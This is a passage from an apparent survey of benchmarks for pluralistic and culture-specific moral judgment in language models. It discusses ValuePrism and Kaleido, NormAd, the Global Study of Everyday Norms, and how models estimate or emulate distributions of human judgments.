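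The tests also compared average agreement over all the entries. On average, liberals agreed with 83% of them and conservatives with 80%. These averages can be close even when the groups disagree sharply about particular entries, because opposite disagreements can cancel out. Eight of nine conservatives but only four of 16 liberals agreed that giving people things for free may undermine personal responsibility. Eleven of 14 liberals but none of three conservatives agreed that redistributing rich people's land to the poor may lead to more efficient use of it. These two entries are among the most extreme of 683, so chance probably exaggerates the differences.

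A larger sample would help with these problems, but people would still be approving a list rather than writing their own. Suppose someone's main objection to the lie about the speech is that her friend asked for an honest opinion. If she reads a list with honesty, kindness and the friend's self-esteem, she may agree with all three and not notice that her own reason is missing. We also can't tell from her approval whether she would have listed kindness unprompted or gives it any weight.

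The wording also makes approval easier. Kaleido's training data has many sentences such as "if you value honesty, it may be better to tell the truth", which are hard to disagree with because they are conditional and claim only that something may be better. For example, everyone in the study accepted the claim, in one entry, that telling a company about its security flaws might promote openness but that the information could be dangerous in the wrong hands.

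A better test would be to have people list their own considerations before they see GPT-4's, then count what is missing from each list. Other researchers have since moved toward this by deriving a taxonomy of 60 values from reasons people wrote themselves.

Sorensen and colleagues also compared ValuePrism with the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They extracted 41 rights from the declaration, retrieved the 20 closest ValuePrism entries for each, and checked them by hand for a match. They found a match for every right except protection from arbitrary interference with privacy, family and home. The search may have missed a match, because GPT-4 listed "right to privacy" for declaring one's full income to the tax office. The comparison is decent evidence that the dataset's vocabulary is broad, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 listed each right in the situations where that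 right matters.

### Kaleido's four tasks

Kaleido is a version of Flan-T5 that the researchers trained on GPT-4's entries. It comes in five sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, and the main model has three billion. Kaleido performs four tasks, shown here for "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings".

| Task | What the model receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | The situation | "Value: Honesty" |
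| Relevance | The situation and "economic well-being" | No |
| Valence | The situation and "friend's well-being" | Supports |
| Explanation | The situation and "honesty" | A sentence connecting honesty to the lie |

For relevance and valence, Kaleido also gives the probability of each answer, so it can give a consideration a 0.9 probability of being relevant instead of just labeling it relevant. These probabilities change with the details of the situation. When Leticia kisses Marco, consent could count for or against the kiss, but if he doesn't agree to it, consent counts against it. Health isn't usually relevant to a kiss, but if Marco is sick, it becomes relevant and counts against it.

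GPT-4 hadn't written any examples of irrelevant considerations, so the researchers made them for the relevance training data by pairing a situation with an entry written for a different situation, such as "making dinner that I like but nobody else does" with "punctuality". The relevance score therefore estimates whether GPT-4 would have listed an entry for a given situation. The three-billion-parameter model distinguished real from mismatched entries 88.4% of the time on new situations.

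To produce a full list, the researchers built a system around the model:

1. Kaleido generates 100 candidate values, rights and duties.
2. It scores each candidate's relevance, and the system drops those below a threshold. Values, rights and duties have separate thresholds.
3. Starting with the most relevant candidate, the system keeps each one only if its wording and meaning are not too close to an entry of the same type already on the list.

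The researchers chose the thresholds that made Kaleido's lists overlap most with GPT-4's on a set of validation situations. The number and mix of considerations in Kaleido's lists therefore also reflect GPT-4's tendencies.

### Comparing the lists with GPT-4's

Crowdworkers compared lists from Kaleido and GPT-4 for 200 situations, with two people judging each pair. They chose which list was more complete, which was more accurate, and which they preferred overall. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each version of Kaleido won against GPT-4, where 50 would be a tie.

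| Version | Entries per list | Overall | Completeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaleido, 11 billion parameters | 8.3 | 58.3 | 71.1 | 62.5 |
| Kaleido, 3 billion | 8.2 | 55.5 | 65.1 | 58.9 |
| Same, set to give longer lists | 11.1 | 58.0 | 86.1 | 69.0 |
| Same, without the relevance filter | 11.2 | 51.9 | 81.4 | 64.3 |
| Same, set to give shorter lists | 5.0 | 39.0 | 27.4 | 32.4 |
| GPT-4 | 7.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

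*VALUEFLOW* (2026), a later paper on steering models by values, repeats the finding that people preferred Kaleido's lists for coverage and accuracy. However, list length explains much of this preference. A longer list should be more complete, but there is no reason for it to be more accurate, since the accuracy question was about which list had fewer mistakes or a higher fraction of relevant entries. Annotators still preferred the long lists on accuracy, and the short ones lost badly. They also agreed with each other on accuracy less than half the time.

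The relevance filter seems to help. Lists of 11 entries won 58.0% of the overall comparisons when the filter was used and 51.9% when it wasn't, so length can't explain the difference. All the comparisons were against the 2023 version of GPT-4, so they don't show how Kaleido would compare with a current model.

The researchers also compared Kaleido's relevance scores for about 700 entries with the share of people who found each entry relevant, based on 18 judgments per entry. The correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.31 across the five model sizes, so the scores account for at most about a tenth of the variation in that share.

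The test was hard in that it left little variation to predict, since all the entries came from GPT-4's lists and annotators mostly agreed about relevance. By a rough calculation from the annotators' agreement, even a perfect predictor would have reached a correlation of only about 0.77, but Kaleido's 0.3 is far below that. Kaleido is good at recognizing irrelevant values, such as punctuality in the case of an unpopular dinner, but poor at telling which plausible considerations people find most relevant. The largest version had the lowest correlation, and Sorensen and colleagues suspect that it was overconfident.

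### False balance

A system that looks for considerations on both sides may also invent them, for example by contriving an argument for cruelty. This would resemble false balance in journalism, which gives a baseless position the same standing as a sound one.

To test for this, Sorensen and colleagues wrote descriptions of ten bad acts and ten good ones for which they could think of no reasonable counterargument. Kaleido produced nothing in favour of the bad acts and nothing against the good ones. This is limited evidence, as the researchers say. A system that invented a reason in one case out of ten would still pass all 20 about 12% of the time. The wording of several descriptions also rules out a counterargument, such as "breaking a promise without a good reason" and "give to those in need if you can afford to".

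Contrived reasons are more likely where an act is odd but not monstrous. For "killing a potato to save a frog", GPT-4 suggested that choosing which being lives could show a lack of respect for nature. Only 24% of participants in the representation study agreed. For high-fiving someone because their dog has died, Kaleido listed compassion as a consideration in favour, with an explanation about showing empathy to the owner. That example is one of ten outputs the researchers picked at random.

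Wu and Bodhwani (2026) conclude in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a response can be diverse and still include viewpoints that the relevant population doesn't support, so anyone who claims to cover a range of views needs evidence that people hold or accept them. This is right, but it's hard to turn into a rule. A dataset that dropped every consideration accepted by fewer than a quarter of people would lose the defense of the potato, but it would also lose a religious minority's sincere objection to some common practice. Filtering reasons by popularity can therefore silence people, as majority verdicts do.

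### From a list to a verdict

Kaleido's creators didn't design it to make judgments, but they showed that a simple formula can turn its lists into one. For an action $a$, the overall valence is

$$V(a) = \sum_{v} R(v \mid a)\, V(v \mid a),$$

where the sum runs over all the values, rights and duties on the list. $R(v \mid a)$ is the relevance of consideration $v$ to the action, and $V(v \mid a)$ is its valence. In the simplest case, the valence is 1 for "supports", −1 for "opposes" and 0 for "either".

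Suppose Kaleido lists two considerations for the lie about the speech. Honesty opposes the lie and has a relevance of 0.9, while the friend's well-being supports it and has a relevance of 0.8. The table shows how the total changes when the list also includes a near-duplicate of either one. The scores are invented.

| List | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty; friend's well-being | −0.9 + 0.8 | −0.1 |
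| The same, plus a duty of truthfulness (0.7, opposes) | −0.9 + 0.8 − 0.7 | −0.8 |
| The same two, plus a duty of kindness (0.7, supports) | −0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 | +0.6 |

The lie is the same in every row, but the verdict moves from nearly balanced to firmly against it when the opposing side gets a second name, and to clearly in favour when the supporting side does.

The system's check for duplicates wouldn't catch either addition, because it compares values only with values and duties only with duties. GPT-4's list for robbery has the same kind of overlap, with property listed as both a right and a duty, and survival as both a value and a duty. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, found at least one redundant entry in 16,123 of ValuePrism's 31,028 situations, or 52%, although the dataset's documentation lists no known redundancies.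 They used a language model to decide which entries had the same meaning, and its decisions matched their own on about 90% of 100 test pairs, so the count is approximate.

Better software could remove more duplicates, but someone has to decide what counts as a duplicate. The speaker's honesty and the friend's right to the truth might be one consideration under two names, or they might be two separate reasons, one about the speaker's character and the other about what the friend is owed. Moral philosophers could argue about this at length, but the question has to be settled before the formula can add anything up.

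Another problem is that the formula weights values by relevance, and a relevant value isn't necessarily an important one. If someone shouts at a stranger to warn him about a falling branch, safety and courtesy are both relevant. Both could score close to 1, and the formula would then treat the rudeness as about as serious as the injury. It also allows enough minor benefits to outweigh any right or duty, although Sorensen and colleagues define duties as reasons that competing concerns don't easily override. Pluralists who think that values have no common unit will object that the formula measures them all on one scale.

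An advantage of the calculation is that a user can see which entries produced a verdict and set the weight of any they reject to zero. But someone who wants to ignore honesty would also have to find the duty of truthfulness and set its weight to zero.

The researchers tested the formula on four parts of the Commonsense Norm Bank. Kaleido had no training on these labels, and it matched them 77.9% of the time on ETHICS and 75.4% on Moral Stories. Always giving the most common label would have scored about 50%, and Delphi, which had been trained on such labels, scored about 86%. On Social Chemistry, Kaleido's 48.2% was barely better than the 46.7% for the most common label. Adjusting the outputs with a simple statistical model raised Kaleido's score to 63.0%, so the lists evidently contained useful information that the original formula did not use. But these tests measure agreement with gold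 labels, so a high score would not show that a list included the considerations against the gold label.

### Entropy and contested cases

Kaleido's lists may be more useful for identifying hard cases than for deciding them. When strong considerations conflict, people who weigh them differently will tend to disagree. Sorensen and colleagues therefore predicted that the entropy of the formula's output, which is high when no valence dominates, would be higher for contested cases.

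They tried this on two collections. The first, MoralChoice, contains 687 moral scenarios with low ambiguity and 680 with high ambiguity. The second consists of rules of thumb from Social Chemistry. Crowdworkers had estimated how many people would agree with each rule, and the researchers compared rules estimated at 99% or more with those estimated below 50%. In both collections, higher entropy predicted the contested class, although Kaleido had not been trained for this.

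This is one of the paper's more interesting findings because the signal comes from considerations rather than votes. A dataset builder could use it to decide which items need a hundred annotators and which need five. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers compared only the extremes, leaving out the large middle, and chose the dividing line that worked best on the data. The Social Chemistry labels are also guesses about what other people think, not counts of what they said.

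High entropy also doesn't show how evenly people are split. An act with one strong reason on each side may divide people 50 to 50, or 90 to 10 if nearly everyone prioritizes the same reason. Near-duplicates can affect the entropy too. If we divide each side's total by the sum of both, the two-item list for the lie has 53% opposition and an entropy of 0.997 bits, close to the maximum of 1. Adding the duty of truthfulness raises the opposition to 67% and lowers the entropy to 0.918 bits, so the lie looks less contested.

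### Later work with the dataset

Some researchers who built on ValuePrism have treated GPT-4's entries as if people had written them. *Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) describes ValuePrism as 31,000 situations with 218,000 annotations and includes it among datasets with "rater rationales". Its method groups annotations by the values behind them, then trains a model to give accurate probabilities within each group. Such groups might reflect real differences of outlook when the raters are human, but ValuePrism's only rater is GPT-4, so a "value group" there is a cluster of GPT-4's explanations.

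For one version, Parappan and Henao used another language model to sort the entries into psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten universal values. Psychologists checked samples and agreed with 95% of the classifications. This supports the sorting, but it does not show that anyone holds the views in the entries.

Fu and colleagues call the entries "human reference perspectives" and write that human annotators assessed each one, but annotators checked only about a tenth of the situations. They acknowledge that GPT-4's lists may be biased towards majority values. They aimed to train small language models to present several views in a single answer, instead of relying on a prompt or combining several models.

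They first removed redundant entries, discarded situations with only one or two distinct perspectives, and used the language model Qwen3-14B to write more perspectives for situations with fewer than five left. This left 30,781 situations. They then used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers with a program and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. An answer can get up to 1.5 points for *coverage*, the share of reference perspectives that it matches, and up to 0.3 for *uniqueness*, the share of its own perspectives that are distinct. It can get another 0.2 for following the required format.

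To measure coverage, the program pairs a perspective in the answer with a reference perspective only if each is the other's closest match and they are similar enough. Each perspective can belong to only one pair, so a vague sentence about "respecting others" can't earn credit for five references. Without the reward for uniqueness, answers kept getting longer during training, apparently because extra text raised coverage.

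The table compares results on situations from the revised dataset and on OP-Bench, a separate benchmark of social and political questions. The first score, from 0 to 100, measures how strongly the answers imply the reference perspectives. "Prompted" models had instructions to give several views, while the trained ones did so without being told.

| Model | Revised ValuePrism | OP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
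| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training improved scores on both tests, so the models learned more than the style of one dataset. The trained models outscored GPT-5.4, a much larger model, on the first test but not on OP-Bench. This is probably because the first test gives higher scores to answers that resemble lists by GPT-4 and Qwen3-14B, and the models were trained on thousands of those lists. A perspective that many people hold but that is missing from the lists would get no credit on that test, and could lower the uniqueness score if the program wrongly counted it as a repeat.

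Another approach is to choose the vocabulary of values in advance. *VISPA* (2026) combines Schwartz's values with cultural dimensions, moral frameworks and ideas from research outside Western, educated and wealthy societies. It argues that relying on one framework, such as a fixed set of Western values, would erase distinctions between these sources. A published taxonomy is easier to criticize than the values GPT-4 associates with a situation, though someone still has to choose which traditions it includes.

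A medical benchmark from May 2026 is also called VALUEPRISM but appears unrelated to the 2023 dataset. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) used it to examine how language models discuss clinical cases where values from medical ethics conflict. The models' written answers averaged 0.86 out of 1 for how fully they mentioned the values on both sides. The measure counts mentions, so a model that always recommends surgery could score as well as one that adapts its recommendation to the patient's wishes, as long as both mention those wishes.

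## Benchmarks that tie norms to a country or culture

Honesty and kindness may matter everywhere in judging the lie about the speech, but people in one country might forgive it more readily than people in another. Cultural conditioning changes the question from "is this acceptable?" to "is this acceptable in society C?" In the notation $P(j \mid q, \pi)$, the model receives the population $\pi$ as part of the question. Two labels that look contradictory can then both be correct, since finishing everything on the plate may please a host in one country and offend one in another.

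A benchmark can record a society's judgment as a single verdict or as an average of people's ratings. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) gives each story about etiquette one verdict for one country. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) presents results from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which asked people in 90 societies to rate the same acts and averaged the ratings within each society.

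| | NormAd | Global Study of Everyday Norms |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 75 countries | 90 societies |
| Items | About 2,600 short stories, different for each country | 150 scenarios, nearly all rated in every society |
| Target | "Yes", "no" or "neutral" | Average rating from −2.5 to 2.5 |
| Where the target comes from | Written descriptions of each country's etiquette | 25,422 survey participants |

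The survey can be used to test whether a model correctly estimates how much Egypt and Japan differ over the same act. NormAd cannot, though it can test whether a model correctly identifies a particular Egyptian custom.

### Who wrote and checked NormAd

NormAd's norms come from the etiquette pages of the Cultural Atlas, a website that Australian organisations set up to teach the Australian public about other cultures. The Atlas draws on interviews with members of each community. Community experts, religious leaders and academics check its contents.

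For each country and topic, GPT-4-turbo used these norms to write three stories in which someone follows a norm, three in which someone breaks one, and three neutral ones. It also wrote a rule of thumb for each story and a more general value behind the rule. GPT-4 then checked the stories and rules against each other over three rounds, and the researchers had the model rewrite any that didn't fit.

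People checked only samples of the stories. Three crowdworkers from the United States, Mexico or India reviewed each of 300 stories, judging, for example, whether the rule matched the Atlas and whether the verdict followed from the rule. They approved 84.2% on average. This is reasonable evidence that the stories agree with the Atlas, but not that the Atlas is right, since workers from three countries could hardly judge its accuracy for the other 72.

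The model reads each story with one of three amounts of context. In one story, a dinner guest finishes everything on his plate to show that he enjoyed the meal, and the correct answer for Egypt is "no".

| Context | What the model receives with the story |
|---|---|
| Rule | It is correct to leave a little food on the plate as a sign of abundance and appreciation |
| Value and country | Appreciation of the host's effort; Egypt |
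| Country only | Egypt |

When people are given the rule, the task is mostly reading comprehension, and two graduate students answered correctly on 95.6% of 480 stories. Students from India, China and South Korea who were given the value and country scored 91.6% on stories about their own countries, but there were only 36 of these stories, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. Nobody measured how well people do when given only the country.

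### What the "neutral" stories measure

*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on a corrected release of NormAd. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the two strongest models, overall and for each correct label.

| Model | Context | All stories | "Yes" | "No" | "Neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Rule | 92.8 | 96.3 | 96.9 | 84.1 |
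| | Value and country | 71.5 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 14.7 |
| | Country only | 65.3 | 96.2 | 91.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Rule | 89.5 | 98.3 | 96.2 | 71.8 |
| | Value and country | 62.6 | 96.5 | 73.9 | 10.2 |
| | Country only | 55.9 | 96.5 | 62.3 | 1.0 |

Most of the drop in the overall scores comes from the neutral stories, which a model that sees only the country has almost no way to get right. A story is "neutral" if it has nothing to do with a particular rule, which GPT-4 took from a different part of the world. When the prompt leaves out that rule, the model can't tell what the story is supposed to be irrelevant to. The overall scores are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that even recent models know little about other countries' etiquette.

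In one story labeled "neutral", a guest greets her host and thanks her before leaving. The rule is about dressing neatly, so "neutral" is a sensible answer for anyone who can see the rule. Someone who sees only the country has to judge whether thanking a host is acceptable in Peru, and "neutral" is a strange answer to that question. The choice of country is also arbitrary, since GPT-4 originally wrote the story for Austria.

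Neutral stories make up 30.5% of the benchmark, so a model that gets all of them wrong can't score above 69.5%. On the remaining stories, when given only the country, Gemini judged about 94% correctly and GPT-5.6 Luna about 80%. Luna's main weakness was recognising violations. It approved of nearly all the acceptable behaviour, but also of many violations. Rao and colleagues saw a similar tendency to answer "yes" in 2024 models.

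Singh, Pathak and colleagues recommend asking separately whether a rule applies and whether the person followed it. This worked for the two strongest models. The five small open models still mixed up the two questions. When given the rule, they were on average 38 percentage points more likely to say the rule didn't apply if someone had broken it.

### Ninety societies rate the same acts

The Global Study of Everyday Norms combines 15 behaviours, such as laughing, flirting and reading a newspaper, with ten situations, such as a funeral, a library and a party. Each participant rated how appropriate a random subset of these combinations were on a six-point scale, coded from −2.5 to 2.5. A society's average for one combination therefore comes from about 54 ratings.

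People in those societies gave the answers between July 2023 and May 2024, mostly online and in local languages. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues found that societies that put care and liberty ahead of purity and loyalty tend to be more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but stricter about behaviour that inconveniences others. Cultures therefore differ in more ways than how strict or relaxed they are overall.

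Only 15,599 of the 25,422 participants passed the attention check, and the pass rate varied widely between societies. Random clicking pulls an average towards the middle of the scale, so careless answers could look like a cultural difference. The researchers repeated their analysis with only the participants who passed, to show that poor data in some societies didn't explain their findings.

### Separating size from pattern

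A model can misjudge how much societies differ, or which are stricter. Suppose societies A, B and C give an act average ratings of −1, 0 and 1.

| | A | B | C | Spread compared with the survey | Correlation with the survey | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1 | 0 | 1 | | | |
| First model | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 0.33 |
| Second model | 1 | 0 | −1 | 100% | −1 | 1.33 |
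| Same answer for all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | Undefined | 0.67 |

The first model orders the countries correctly but predicts differences between them that are half their real size. The second predicts differences of exactly the right size but reverses the order, which is worse than ignoring country altogether.

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, measured both kinds of error in four models. They asked each model to estimate the average rating that people from a named society would give a scenario, repeated every question five times, and averaged the answers. They explored GPT-5's results first, then preregistered the prediction that three other models would also make societies look too similar.

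For each scenario, they compared the spread of the estimates across societies with the spread in the survey and correlated the two sets of numbers. The table averages the results over all 150 scenarios. The last column shows how well the models ranked the scenarios within a single society.

| Model | Spread compared with the survey | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
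| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The models were good at estimating which acts a society accepts more than others, but poor at estimating which societies accept a given act more than others do. Survey noise explains only a little of the poor performance on comparisons between societies. After correcting for it, the spread was still only 47–54% of its measured size. Correlations rose to 0.26–0.40 after correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' answers. None of the four models is its developer's newest, so later ones may do better.

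The small spread may sound like the main failure, but the weak correlation matters more. A forecaster who isn't sure which societies are strict should keep the estimates close together. Let $r$ be the correlation across societies and $k$ the spread of the estimates divided by the true spread. If a model gets the overall average right, its mean squared error as a share of the true variance is

$$1 + k^2 - 2rk,$$

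which is lowest when $k = r$. On a scenario with Gemini's average figures, the best spread would be 33% of the true one, not 47%. Its error there would be 0.91, only 9% better than giving every society the same rating. With Claude's figures it would be 1.00, no improvement at all. Stretching the estimates to the right overall size would make them less accurate unless the models also learned which societies differ and how.

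### Kissing, talking and development

The correlations that make up this average varied widely by behaviour. For GPT-5, the correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Largely the same behaviours were easy for all four models.

Models did better on behaviours that people object to as vulgar. The survey asked some participants what someone who disapproved of an act would see as its main problem. The larger the share who chose "vulgar", the more accurate all four models tended to be, even after controlling for how much societies differed. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgarity, which gives models more to learn from. This is plausible because a travel guide is more likely to warn readers about kissing in public than about talking on a bus. But the analysis covers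 only 15 behaviours, so it can't establish the reason.

Estimates were also more accurate for more developed societies. The researchers first removed each society's general tendency to rate acts higher or lower than the model expected. The remaining error correlated at −0.52 to −0.77 with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure based on income, education and life expectancy. This may not mean that the models know rich countries better.

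However, the more developed societies also tended to have more typical norms, and their ratings varied more from one scenario to another. Both make a society easier to predict. Adjusting for these differences removed most of the link with development, and all of it for some models. The wider variation probably helps because the models exaggerate the contrast between acceptable and unacceptable acts, which causes smaller errors where the real contrast is large. Development and variation in ratings are closely related, so the data can't fully separate their effects.

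### Asking in the local language

All these prompts were in English, while the survey's participants answered in their own languages. To test whether this put the models at a disadvantage, Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies, using the survey's translations. Correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the shortfall in spread shrank by 22% to 69%, depending on the model.

Claude Opus 4.6's results show why both measures are necessary. In local languages, the spread of its ratings doubled from 41% to 82% of the survey's, but its correlation rose only from 0.242 to 0.285. Its ratings varied much more between societies but were not much more accurate about which societies were stricter. The language itself may have changed how the model used the scale.

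Algeria and Saudi Arabia allow a cleaner test because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the measured differences between the two countries, whether prompted in English or Arabic. A prompt in Arabic may suggest a broad region, but the language alone can't indicate that Algerians and Saudis disagree.

### Naming a country, or leaving it out

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice don't mention where they live. When Eriksson and colleagues didn't name a society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. But the models' ratings weren't unusually close to Americans' actual survey answers, which ranked between 4th and 24th closest among 90 societies.

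*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar default in three smaller open models, using 9,261 scenarios that another language model wrote from the Cultural Atlas. Each model gave free-text advice about a situation, such as what a host should do with a wrapped birthday present. According to the Atlas, a host in Indonesia doesn't open it straight away. Two language models then judged whether the advice followed the documented norm, and the table gives the percentage of answers that did.

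| Information given with the situation | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| Country and true norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Country and false norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

When the prompt didn't name a country, the models' advice fitted five English-speaking countries better than the rest by 22 to 26 percentage points. Naming the country cut this gap to 7 to 9 points. Multiple-choice tests can overstate how well prepared a model is. Given only the country, the models picked the right one of two options 76–87% of the time, well above their scores for free-form advice.

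Naming the country in the prompt doesn't help every model. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) used norms from NormAd to test three older models in open-ended conversations. When the prompt named the country, the share of answers that misled users about norms between people fell from 22% to 16% for Gemini 2 Flash, stayed at 15% for GPT-4o and rose from 4% to 7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These figures are provisional because language models judged the violations and no human experts checked their decisions.

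Cheng and colleagues also separate norms between people from norms for the AI system's own conduct. Arriving on time for dinner is a norm between people, but a chatbot would itself break a privacy norm if it asked a Canadian user about her salary. The two kinds of norms need different tests because a system may explain a custom correctly and still address the user rudely.

### When the stated norm is false

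When Arif and colleagues added a false norm, such as "Gifts are opened immediately upon receiving" for Indonesia, the share of answers that followed the documented norm was 32 to 47 percentage points lower than when they named only the country (last row of the table above). The models also did worse than with no cultural information.

Llama and Gemma retained their knowledge of the documented norms even when the prompt stated a false one. On questions they had answered correctly from the country alone, adding the false norm left Llama following the documented norm on 25.5% and Gemma on 17.6%. Blocking the models' internal access to the false sentence raised these figures to 88.9% and 85.7%.

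The models' answers depended heavily on how the prompt presented the false norm. When the prompt credited it to a guide to local customs, no model followed the documented norm more than 7.5% of the time. When the user added a note of doubt, Llama followed the documented norm 43.2% of the time, Gemma 59.5% and Qwen 91.0%. A system that looks up customs in documents would present errors in the more persuasive form, as claims backed by a source.

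This is a risk for systems that supply norms automatically. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write down the norms relevant to a request and pass them to a second model, which answers. If a user asks about sunscreen, for example, the system may add advice about local expectations for clothing. On a test of 483 cultural questions, 76.8% of its answers included at least one expected norm, compared with 52.4% when the second model answered alone.

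Most of this gain came from adding a separate step, since an untrained version of the first model already reached 72.7%. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 84.3% in the same role. In a human check of 50 scenarios, the untrained version with a few examples in its prompt scored 75%, compared with 73% for the trained version. On average, about half of the claims about norms in the trained system's answers matched an expected norm. Some of the other claims may have been true, but the second model would have had little basis for rejecting false ones.

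Training can make a model less likely to accept a false norm. Arif and colleagues first fine-tuned the three models on correct advice for named countries. This improved their answers when the prompt gave only the country, but made them even more likely to accept a false norm. Adding examples that corrected false norms raised the share of answers that followed the documented norm to 85–92%, but also made the models somewhat less likely to follow true norms.

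"False" here means contrary to the Cultural Atlas. If a user says her family in Jakarta opens presents immediately, a model with this training might correct her about her own family. The researchers acknowledge that a model trained to resist false claims could dismiss someone describing a real custom of their community. One possible solution is for the model to check claims about what people in Indonesia do, but treat what a user says about her own family as information about her.

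### Disagreement within a country

A benchmark that assigns one verdict per country still uses a single gold label, but for a smaller group. Suppose that 60% of people in country A and 40% in country B would accept the lie about the speech. The majority labels are "acceptable" for A and "wrong" for B, as if the two countries had opposite views. Yet two randomly chosen people from A would agree only slightly more often (52% of the time) than a person from A and a person from B (48%).

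Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Atlas gives only the dominant account of each country's norms and leaves out differences between regions and social classes. A model that learned NormAd perfectly would give that account to everyone who mentions the country, including people who grew up there with other customs.

The survey's averages have the same problem in a milder form. An average of 0 could mean that everyone is nearly indifferent, or that half the participants chose −2.5 and half chose 2.5. The individual ratings distinguish these cases, but a comparison of averages doesn't use them.

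This hidden disagreement is probably large. Eriksson and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of the variance between the societies' averages is sampling noise. Averaging 54 ratings divides their variance by 54, so for that much noise to remain, the variance of individual ratings within a society must be roughly ten times the variance of the societies' true averages. This calculation is rough, and the individual variance includes carelessness and differences in how people use the scale. Even so, a person's country seems to predict their own rating only weakly, as do other demographic details.

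The participants may also differ from the societies they represent. Students made up at least 55% of the full sample, and their average share across societies was 70%. Eriksson and colleagues tested whether this mattered in 54 societies and found a correlation of 0.98 between student averages and full-sample averages. But when most participants are students, the two averages come largely from the same people and can't differ much. Comparing students with non-students would have been a better test.

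Stronger evidence comes from three measures of broader values, such as belief in God. The survey's national averages on these measures correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those from representative surveys. The samples therefore seem good enough to compare societies on broad values, though this doesn't show that students judge flirting at work as older people would.

The best reply to these objections is that people need to know local norms to predict how others will react to their conduct. Someone who gives a birthday present in Indonesia may feel hurt when the host puts it aside unopened, unless she knows this is customary. Knowing a custom is just as useful to someone who rejects it, because she can then predict how others will react. Rao and colleagues likewise present NormAd as a way to measure adaptability, not to prescribe cultural standards, and whether anyone ought to follow a local norm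 is a separate question.

This justifies collecting norms by country, but it does little to justify reducing them to one verdict. A guest who learns that 95% of people would mind a joke will probably keep it to herself, but if she learns that 55% would mind, she may decide she knows her hosts well enough to tell it. Researchers could ask models what share of participants in each society put an act on the inappropriate half of the scale, then check the answers against the survey's existing ratings.

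## Comparing language models with the spread of human moral judgment

A classifier trained on soft labels gives a probability for each verdict, but a chatbot usually gives a single answer. One answer about whether the lie about the speech was acceptable can't match a 60 to 40 split among people. To compare a chatbot with a group of people, researchers ask it the same question many times and calculate the share of each answer.

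### Scoring a model by repeated sampling

Language models pick each word at random, weighted by probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable word, and at temperature 1 it uses its probabilities unchanged.

If $N_i$ people judged dilemma $i$, a researcher can ask the model for a verdict $N_i$ times and calculate the gap

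$$\Delta_i = \left|P_i^{\text{human}} - P_i^{\text{model}}\right|,$$

where each $P$ is the share of "acceptable" answers. With two possible answers, this is the total variation distance. If six out of ten people accept the lie and the model accepts it nine times out of ten, the gap is 30 percentage points.

Even a perfect model would have a gap between the human and model shares of "acceptable" judgments, because both shares come from limited samples. For example, if a community is evenly split and the model outputs "acceptable" with a probability of 0.5, the two shares will differ by about 10 percentage points on average with 32 judgments from each.

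*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes three other ways to get a distribution from a model. A researcher can read the probability the model assigns to each answer, ask it for 30 draws in one reply, or ask it to state the percentages. Reading the probabilities is a shortcut for repeated sampling, but asking for percentages gives the model a different task.

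### Producing a split and estimating one

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) calls the two tasks *emulation* and *estimation*. In emulation, the model answers as one person would, and many such answers form a distribution. In estimation, the model predicts the distribution directly, as the models did when they estimated each society's average rating of everyday behaviour.

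A model can be good at estimating a distribution and very bad at emulating it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It chose A in all 200 calls, but correctly gave 70% and 30% when asked to describe the distribution.

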